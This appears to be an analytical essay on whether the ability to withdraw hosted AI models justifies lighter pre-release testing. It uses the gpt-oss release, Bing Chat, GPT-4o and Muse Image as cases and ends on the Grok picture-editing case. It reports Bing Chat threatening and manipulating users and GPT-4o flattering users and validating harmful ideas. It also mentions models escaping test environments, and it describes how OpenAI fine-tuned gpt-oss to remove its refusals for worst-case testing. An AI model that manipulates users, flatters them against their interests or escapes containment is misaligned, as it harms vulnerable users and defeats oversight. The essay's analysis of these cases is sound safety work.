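Supporters of open weights often accept that release is irreversible but deny that this should settle whether to allow it. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentator concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But he would allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. He asks regulators to consider their confidence in a risk estimate as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. As of August 2025, he saw little evidence that open models were materially adding to the existing risk of catastrophe.

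The commentator also disputes that a developer's control over its model should be the main defence. Other people can block the same harm further along, such as banks that stop fraudulent payments and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous materials. Restrictions also have drawbacks that the irreversibility argument tends to leave out. If the best models are always hosted, everyone else has to rent them from a few companies and can't inspect them, adapt them or keep sensitive data from those companies. Developers had already shared more than 300,000 modified versions of three families of open models. The commentator would still accept outside evaluation before release and a documented decision.

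His demand for confident evidence is hardest to defend when the decision is irreversible, since a regulator who allows a dangerous open model can't act on better evidence later. But a restriction may also be hard to reverse if it drives open developers out of business, and the commentary is right that regulators should count that loss.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than hosted models and other tools people already have. It also needs clear evidence that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger and not just shift access to another country or website. This test covers both open and hosted releases, but only where product safeguards and rules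 on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. In July 2026, Buytaert hadn't seen public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, but he expected one to.

The test is the same for every model, but it would probably stop fewer hosted releases, because a host has a better chance of preventing the danger in time. Reversibility would affect the result only by changing the risk.

Solaiman and colleagues offer a different reason not to rely on the form of release. A model's effects depend on who can use it in practice. A simple chat page lets malicious people with few technical skills use a hosted model, but they may be unable to run a very large open-weight one. Hosting therefore makes a model easier to correct but can also make it available to more people who would misuse it.

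### The tests OpenAI ran before publishing weights

OpenAI added checks before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 because it could not undo the release. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first ran its usual tests on the larger model, which fell below the level the company calls High for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities. It then asked whether an attacker could push the model to High in the biological and chemical or cyber categories, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

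Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI tried to answer these questions by attacking its own model. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, a training method that in this case rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped to nearly zero, and it performed as well as before on general science questions.

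They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it specialist questions and letting it browse the web. Because the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they also had another OpenAI model insert errors into real procedures for the first model to practise on. To make it better at cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking puzzles in an environment where it could run commands.

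Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher, and it fell short of experts at correcting laboratory procedures. It also did worse in cybersecurity. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount to the biological abilities available from open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decided that the model had not reached High even after this training, and OpenAI published the weights.

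The comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious training. The worst-case estimate is less certain, because OpenAI's own policy treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better methods. A company that hosts its model can test it again as methods improve and restrict it if necessary. OpenAI can't restrict copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so it had to make one judgment with 2025 methods that would apply for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

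Wallace and colleagues explain that because OpenAI could not usefully correct gpt-oss after release, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to differential harm, the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. This made the assessment stricter in one respect, since it had to examine what the release would add, but comparing a model with what is already available can also make a release easier to justify. If several developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say it added little, even though the total increase is large. gpt-oss also had to pass the test of absolute ability, which guards against this.

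### The form of release in company safety frameworks

Large AI companies have published frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The general thresholds it quotes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta depend on a model's abilities or on how much it helps someone cause a disaster, not on whether the company plans to host the model. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that METR examined.

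The frameworks treat open weights differently, though indirectly. All four companies commit to protecting the weights of their more dangerous models against theft. Publishing those weights would defeat the purpose, so the commitment seems to rule out open release above the threshold, while hosted release remains possible if the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, a model that reaches High may not go on sale until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The wording is the same for hosted and published models. But OpenAI matches its tests to the access an attacker would have, so it fine-tunes the model when testing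 if it intends to release the weights. Publishing the weights of a model that OpenAI already hosts can also require a new assessment.

Hosting does make the requirement easier to meet. The safeguards OpenAI accepts include monitoring that catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and restricting access to people it trusts. A developer can't rely on monitoring once it has published the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster from any release, and that the chance for a model without safeguards is one in 1,000. If monitoring and account bans stop nine attempts out of ten, the company can host the model but can't publish it. Both kinds of release have to meet the same standard, and reversibility counts as part of the evidence that a release meets it.

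That evidence still has to exist before release. OpenAI's staff must report how effective the monitoring is and what risk remains, so being able to ban users later is not enough. How demanding this is depends on how sure the company needs to be, and a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not state a level of assurance. Without one, a company could overrate its own monitoring, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

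The framework also limits which dangers get this treatment. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other things, the harm would be immediate or there would be no feasible way to remedy it. This criterion concerns whether the harm can be reversed, not whether the model can be withdrawn. The company reserves its strictest checks for damage that a correction would probably come too late to prevent, and handles risks such as political persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also recognises that a developer may need strong safeguards against dangers nobody has yet experienced, without waiting to learn from use.

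In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a hosted model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI made this assessment before release even though it could have withdrawn the model afterward. In September it confirmed the rating and began releasing Astra, with the model's full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

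Developers have sometimes done the opposite of what the reversibility argument recommends, taking more care with models they can withdraw. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Claude Opus 4, a hosted model that Anthropic said might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with an updated DeepSeek R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general ability tests in July 2025. DeepSeek published R1's weights with minimal restrictions. General ability isn't the same as skill with weapons, so one model may have been more dangerous than the other. Still, Anthropic, which could have withdrawn its model, was apparently more cautious than DeepSeek. Meta likewise published the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework.

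### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places fewer duties on providers of some models that nobody can withdraw. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts providers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

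The exemption lapses when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that some open models have already passed, as AI Frontiers noted. Above it, providers of both hosted and open models must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The exemption therefore covers documentation, much of which an open developer makes public anyway. Below the threshold, the Act does not require providers to test general-purpose models for catastrophic abilities, even if the models are hosted.

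European legislators did take irreversibility into account. They explained in the Act's preamble that early notice of a model with systemic risk is especially valuable when the provider plans an open-source release, because it may be harder to make the model comply afterwards. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends core safety measures before release for both kinds of model. Since developers can't easily monitor open weights, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

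The US government appears to ask more of models that developers can withdraw than of those they can't. In August 2026, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released, though officials had disclosed little about the programme. He attributes the omission partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and a trade association for smaller technology firms against possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

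MacCarthy wants the same review for hosted and open-weight models. He thinks publishing weights is a separate business choice that doesn't change a company's duty to reduce risk. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that version to need less testing. He also cites researchers who found that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, had escaped its test environment.

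A reviewer can remove an open model's safeguards and test what is left, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the usual objection that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, for instance when the host lets customers fine-tune them. His reply is weaker because the host can then stop them. He also argues that a government could enforce a ban on a dangerous open model through download sites and cloud companies, but he accepts that it would need other countries' help to reach people outside its jurisdiction.

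### Why a lower bar for hosted models goes unstated

None of these companies, governments or writers openly proposes that a developer should test a model less because it can withdraw it. Those who want to distinguish between hosted and open models ask for more before weights go public. Either approach would set a lower bar for hosted models than for open ones, but lighter precaution would remove tests that hosted models already go through. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its usual tests for gpt-oss and added malicious training. Asking more of open weights does not fix inadequate testing of hosted models.

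The published rules also concentrate on catastrophes, where taking less precaution because a model can be withdrawn would be hardest to justify. Companies mostly decide for themselves how much to test for everyday faults that do their damage gradually. If developers do test less because they can roll back a model, they probably do so for these faults and don't announce it, since they have little to gain from telling customers and regulators.

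Hosting explicitly gives a developer permission to release a more dangerous model. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI offered customers ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that it treated as having High capability in biology, while it was checking that even an attacker couldn't raise its open-weight gpt-oss models to that level. OpenAI's framework allowed the release of a High model only with safeguards, which the company had to judge sufficient before customers got access.

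## How well did correction work for Bing Chat and GPT-4o?

The argument for lighter precaution assumes that a developer will notice and correct a fault in its model before the fault does much harm. Microsoft and OpenAI have each had to correct a chatbot that misbehaved in public, and both later explained what went wrong.

### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, and searched the web before answering. Microsoft admitted people gradually from a waiting list. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company wanted to learn how people used and misused the chatbot and fix problems before a wider release.

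Microsoft tested Bing Chat before opening the preview. Starting in late summer 2022, it worked with OpenAI to red-team GPT-4, with experts looking for weaknesses by trying to get harmful answers from the model without any added safeguards. A second team of specialists then put Bing Chat itself through numerous rounds of attack. Microsoft also added safety classifiers and wrote a system prompt to keep answers in line with company policy.

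Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot argued with them, insulted them or tried to manipulate them. The best known was a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

On 15 February, the day before the Times published Roose's account, Microsoft reviewed Bing Chat's first week in *The new Bing & Edge*. It had found that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft explained that very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

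Both explanations fit how the system worked. For each reply, Microsoft's servers sent the model the latest question, the recent conversation, the system prompt and some search results. As a conversation grew, earlier exchanges would have taken up more of that text, leaving Microsoft's instructions a smaller share. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so a quarrel in the history makes another quarrelsome reply more likely, and that reply becomes part of the history for the next one.

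Microsoft did not seem alarmed at this point. It wrote that most people would never run into the problem, thanked those who had tested the chatbot's limits in two-hour sessions, and said it might need to add a tool for restarting a conversation. It also reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-written answers were positive. But on 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft had already described the fault two days earlier, so the publicity probably made the matter urgent.

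The limit was simple to apply because it did not require changing the model's weights. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation history that had been feeding the bad replies. Microsoft said in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those conversations were well past the length at which the trouble began, so long conversations were uncommon but not extremely rare.

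Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a social media backlash against the limit, and within about a week Microsoft had raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. It kept raising them, and also let users choose between more precise and more creative styles of answer. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* recorded the later increase to 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had first said the trouble began. Microsoft had been changing the system daily, so 15 turns may have been safer by then. Microsoft had contained the problem in ten days, but in its April account, about two months later, it still listed the turn limit as its answer to what it now called "conversational drift", and it was still looking for others.

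Microsoft had also received a warning before the launch. A company spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft began testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020 (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. According to The Decoder, the quarrel began when he told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was better than Bing's AI. When he threatened to report its rudeness, it replied that nobody would listen to him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled what Roose and others had encountered.

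Gupta posted his complaint 11 weeks before the launch, but Microsoft still released Bing Chat with no limit on conversation length. It isn't clear whether anyone responsible for the launch read the complaint, and if they did, they may have expected GPT-4 to behave better than the earlier models.

Microsoft said it learned things from the preview that it could not have learned in a laboratory. For instance, it had not fully foreseen that people would talk to a search engine for entertainment. This is a reasonable point in favour of early release. But an ordinary user had already encountered the chatbot's hostility in a smaller test before the preview and written to the company about it.

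### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's case is better documented because the company published two accounts of it within a week. The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. In the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the GPT-4o update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and received them.

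OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trains the model further on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts.

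The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

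An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan and the model could write a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the main signal, an answer's total score is

w × main signal + (1 − w) × users' ratings

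With w at 0.9, the frank answer scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.54, so training favours frankness. With w at 0.6, the scores are 0.60 and 0.66, so training favours flattery. The change happens when w falls below two-thirds. A developer that adds a useful new signal without checking the balance between signals can cause this change without noticing.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy.

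The A/B test was a poor safeguard because of what it measured as well as its size. Its measures included how often people pressed thumbs up and which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI had just trained the model to do well on thumbs-up ratings. If people's liking for agreement had distorted the training, it would distort the test in the same direction, and a flattering model would pass. Microsoft's 71% approval rate was similarly uninformative about Bing Chat, since most people were satisfied while a minority had alarming conversations.

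Some of the expert testers who talked to the model for OpenAI before launch reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy. Others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday and finished on Tuesday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

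Changing GPT‑4o's system prompt was fast but left in place a model whose training still favoured flattery. The rollback was slower but removed that model. The restored version may still have been sycophantic, since OpenAI described it only as more balanced. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, already described plans for further changes to training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery.

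In that first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, on 2 May, it discussed the reward signals and the testers' doubts, and promised to change its release process. It would block launches over behavioural faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also announce even small updates and state their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

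OpenAI responded to a successful rollback by promising to do more before release. It still wrote that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems of tone, but it took the limits of its tests as a reason to improve them. It is harder to know how well OpenAI has kept these promises, since most concern decisions made inside the company.

### Muse Image, July 2026

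Meta's case concerned a feature that worked as designed. At 11:05 a.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2026, Meta released Muse Image, an image generator. Users could name a public Instagram account in a prompt, and Muse Image would make a new picture from that person's photos. Meta had turned this on for every adult with a public account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that anyone who objected had to find the setting and turn it off, and that Meta did not tell people when somebody used their likeness.

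Privacy groups and the talent agency CAA objected, and on Thursday the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta defended its safeguards, which included filters against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. On Friday, Axios quoted Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI lab, as saying the company was still considering what to do. At 3:45 p.m. that day, Meta updated *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) to say that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

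Meta kept the image generator and withdrew only the option to name an account. Some people thought this correction was too limited. Clara Fulks, a content creator who runs a digital-literacy consultancy, told Straight Arrow for *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* that a related setting that let people remix others' content remained on by default. She also said she had never seen Meta pull a feature so fast.

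### How long each correction took

The table divides each exposure window into the time the company took to notice the fault, decide on a response and carry it out. The divisions are approximate because the companies have not said exactly when their staff first recognised each problem. For Bing Chat, the time to notice ends when Microsoft publicly described the fault, and for Muse Image it ends with SAG-AFTRA's warning, though both companies may have known sooner.

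| Case | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to act | Whole window | People exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, hostile replies | Up to 8 days | 2 days | Same day | 10 days | Preview users in over 169 countries; no total in Microsoft's first-week post |
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | About 3 days | Less than a day | Hours for the system prompt, about a day for the rollback | About 3½ days to the first fix, 5 to the full rollback | Up to 500 million a week, the number using ChatGPT |
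| Muse Image, use of people's likeness | Up to 2 days | About 1 day | Same day | 3 days and 5 hours | Adults with public Instagram accounts who had not opted out; Meta gave no total |

These figures support the claim that a developer can correct a hosted model within days. They also suggest that noticing a fault usually takes longer than acting on it. An instant rollback would have saved OpenAI only about one day of five. For Bing Chat, noticing took far longer if counted from Gupta's complaint, which came 12 weeks before Microsoft publicly described the fault.

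A short window can still expose many people. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and although not all of them would have used the new version in those few days, OpenAI probably exposed far more people than Microsoft did in twice the time. If 200 million people used the updated model and one in 100,000 received an answer that did lasting damage, 2,000 people would have suffered such damage before the rollback was complete. The length of the window also doesn't account for harm that continues afterwards, which is at issue in the lawsuits over deaths linked to GPT-4o. In the Muse Image case, Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* noted that opting out did not delete pictures people had already made.

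The faults were also unusually easy to notice. Anyone who reads an insult from a search engine can tell that something is wrong and has good reason to publish it. Many people recognised GPT-4o's flattery from a single screenshot, and Meta's critics needed only to read its announcement and look at their own settings. In effect, millions of users were testing the products for the companies. Developers don't get this help when the fault is a subtle error that users aren't equipped to spot, such as a security flaw in code the model writes. Users who want a harmful answer, such as help with a fraud or a poison, won't complain when they get it.

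GPT-4o falls partway between these. Users often enjoyed the flattery, which is why the A/B test went well, and OpenAI's own early signals were favourable. The fault became obvious when enough people compared their experiences. If the model had flattered only a small group, such as people who confided delusions to it, the public might have taken much longer to notice.

The decisions were also easy. OpenAI could return to the version people had used until the previous week, and few had grown attached to the new one. When it removed GPT-4o itself in August 2025, many users protested and it brought the model back. Microsoft was restricting a preview, and Meta was dropping an option three days old. None of the three companies had to weigh the correction against customers whose businesses depended on the faulty version.

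The table also covers only faults that somebody noticed, so it is best read as evidence of how quickly a large company can correct an obvious fault under public pressure.

### Would cheap checks have caught the faults?

Even if a company can correct such faults quickly, checking for them before release may still be worthwhile if the checks are cheap enough. By the earlier calculation, a test for these faults was worth about $100,000 before an API release, so a $10,000 check would easily pay for itself.

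The obvious check for Bing Chat was to have testers hold long conversations with it and provoke it. If 1% of such conversations turned hostile, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 20 minutes each, they would take 100 hours and cost about $10,000 at $100 an hour. If only one conversation in 1,000 turned hostile, Microsoft would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, at a cost of about $100,000. By the earlier figures, the check would then barely pay for itself.

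By April 2023, Microsoft had built an easier way to test Bing. One AI program played the part of a user, following templates written by Microsoft's experts, and held conversations with the chatbot. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations for harmful content, using guidelines that the company refined until the model's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft doesn't say that this system tested for hostility in particular, but it could presumably have been adapted to do so. An even easier precaution would have been to launch with a generous turn limit and raise it gradually. Since the chatbot's rudeness had already come up in the Indian test, I expect either precaution would have prevented most of the trouble.

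For GPT-4o, OpenAI could have run a few hundred prompts in which users described bad plans, grievances or doubts through both the old and the new version. Reviewers could then have judged which answers were more flattering without knowing which version wrote them. Flattery would have been less likely to win over these reviewers than the people in the A/B test, because the reviewers would have been judging other people's conversations. OpenAI itself called the new version noticeably more sycophantic, so this comparison would very likely have exposed the problem, and it would probably have cost less than the Bing check.

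It is less clear whether OpenAI would have acted on the result. Its testers had already raised doubts, but it released the update because the metrics looked good. A sycophancy score would have supported the testers' doubts with a measurement, but the more important change was probably OpenAI's promise to let such concerns block a launch. A check does little good if a bad result doesn't stop the release, and a developer that knows it can roll back may find it easier to overrule a bad result.

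Meta could have found the problem with Muse Image without a technical test. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a reporter from the technology site CNET took under a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate, and the colleague had no idea until someone told her. Meta knew how the feature worked and had deliberately built an opt-out, but it misjudged how people would react. It could have learned this by asking a few hundred Instagram users or consulting SAG-AFTRA, or avoided the problem by leaving the feature off until each person agreed. Requiring that agreement would have left Meta with far fewer people available to appear in pictures.

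Each of the three companies had a specific reason for concern before release. Microsoft had a complaint on its own forum, OpenAI had its testers' doubts and a written rule against sycophancy, and Meta had thought about consent carefully enough to exclude children and private accounts. This weakens the objection that these checks look easy only because we now know which faults to look for. The objection is stronger in general, since a developer that tested for every conceivable fault of tone, taste and manners would need to do a great deal of work and would still miss some.

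## What harm remains after a model has been corrected?

If a chatbot encourages someone to kill himself, makes a sexual picture of a schoolgirl or helps a spy copy a company's files, changing the model afterwards protects only potential future victims. Each of these harms has been at issue in at least one well-documented case involving a hosted model since 2024. The argument for lighter precaution is weaker if such harms are common or continue for long before the developer notices.

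### Deaths and delusions linked to GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Fortune (2025) reported their allegation that OpenAI's systems had recognised how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. According to Dataconomy, the family later amended the complaint, blaming OpenAI for cutting safety tests short to release GPT-4o in May 2024, and for taking suicide off its list of disallowed topics in February 2025 and telling the model only to take care in risky situations. By the family's count, Adam went from dozens of chats a day in January, 1.6% of them with self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, 17% of them (about 50 a day) with such content.

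OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told it about suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. Much of what each side says could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still keep a boy talking for hours, and it can make things worse for someone who was already at risk.

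Other suits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that her heirs sued both companies. His estate sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the estate's claim that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. In another suit, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

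In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman claims that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false reports, in a clinician's style, that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He allegedly sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Withdrawing GPT-4o would not affect reports that those people had already read.

Most of the California cases are now proceeding together. According to Tech Justice Law, a legal group that represents some of the families, the court in San Francisco joined one of the group's cases with similar ones on 3 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported that by June the joint proceeding covered at least 18 suits and Florida had become the first US state to sue OpenAI. On 13 April a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit continue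 alongside the one over the death of Soelberg's mother. He was deciding whether the two suits overlapped too much and did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. Apparently no jury had reached a verdict by then, so the claims that ChatGPT caused the harm remain allegations.

### What the April 2025 rollback restored

The rollback returned ChatGPT's users to the version of GPT-4o that came before the flattering update. Adam Raine had died 13 days before that update came out. If his parents are right that a fault in the model harmed him, the rollback restored a model with that fault.

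The other cases are also hard to blame on one bad update. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025, two months after the rollback. IBTimes UK reports that, according to her mother's lawsuit, Carrier had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts some 41 times since January 2024, a period that begins before GPT-4o existed. Soelberg's crisis came more than three months after the rollback.

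Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, almost a year after the rollback. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say he had used ChatGPT for homework and hobbies for nearly three years before he began discussing philosophy with it in January 2026. They allege that it reinforced dark ideas about life and death although it knew his age, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days after he asked it directly about ending his life. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model.

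A rollback helps only when some earlier version lacks the fault. If the fault was present at launch, or if several generations share it, the developer must either build a fix or withdraw the model. Tech Justice Law blames one death on a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens. This is a hostile description of iterative deployment, as one would expect from a plaintiff's lawyers. Still, if they can prove that OpenAI cut its tests short, the case will be an example of the lighter precaution that rollback is supposed to make safe.

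OpenAI made other corrections. In a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system to move sensitive messages to a model better suited to them. The system worked one message at a time, so a user could start with GPT-4o, get one answer from another model and then return to GPT-4o. In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 with the help of more than 170 clinicians and, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published its first estimates of how many users were in trouble. The table converts the report's percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that Çelebi (2025) reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

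| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Undesired answers from the updated GPT-5, compared with GPT-4o | Score on hard test cases, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

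These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people would be suicidal or psychotic even if ChatGPT didn't exist, and some of them may have got useful help from it. OpenAI also warns that its estimates could change substantially, because these conversations are rare and hard to identify.

The last two columns are better evidence about the models. Clinicians judged the answers behind the comparison with GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the improvement was similar across the three categories. The scores in the last column come from OpenAI's own automated tests, which it made deliberately difficult. The previous GPT-5's score of 27% means that replacing GPT-4o with a newer model in August had left a good deal to fix, but not that the newer model failed most ordinary users in distress.

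Seventeen months after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI also announced that it would test future models for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide before releasing them. Some of the delay is understandable, since nobody had offered a talkative assistant to hundreds of millions of people before, and the company learned what to test for from their conversations. But it was already testing for suicide and self-harm, and people had already become attached to other chatbots.

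### Grok's pictures of real people

The harm was much easier to see in the case of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posts its replies from a public account on Musk's social network, X. At the end of December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any picture on the site with one click. Many asked it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

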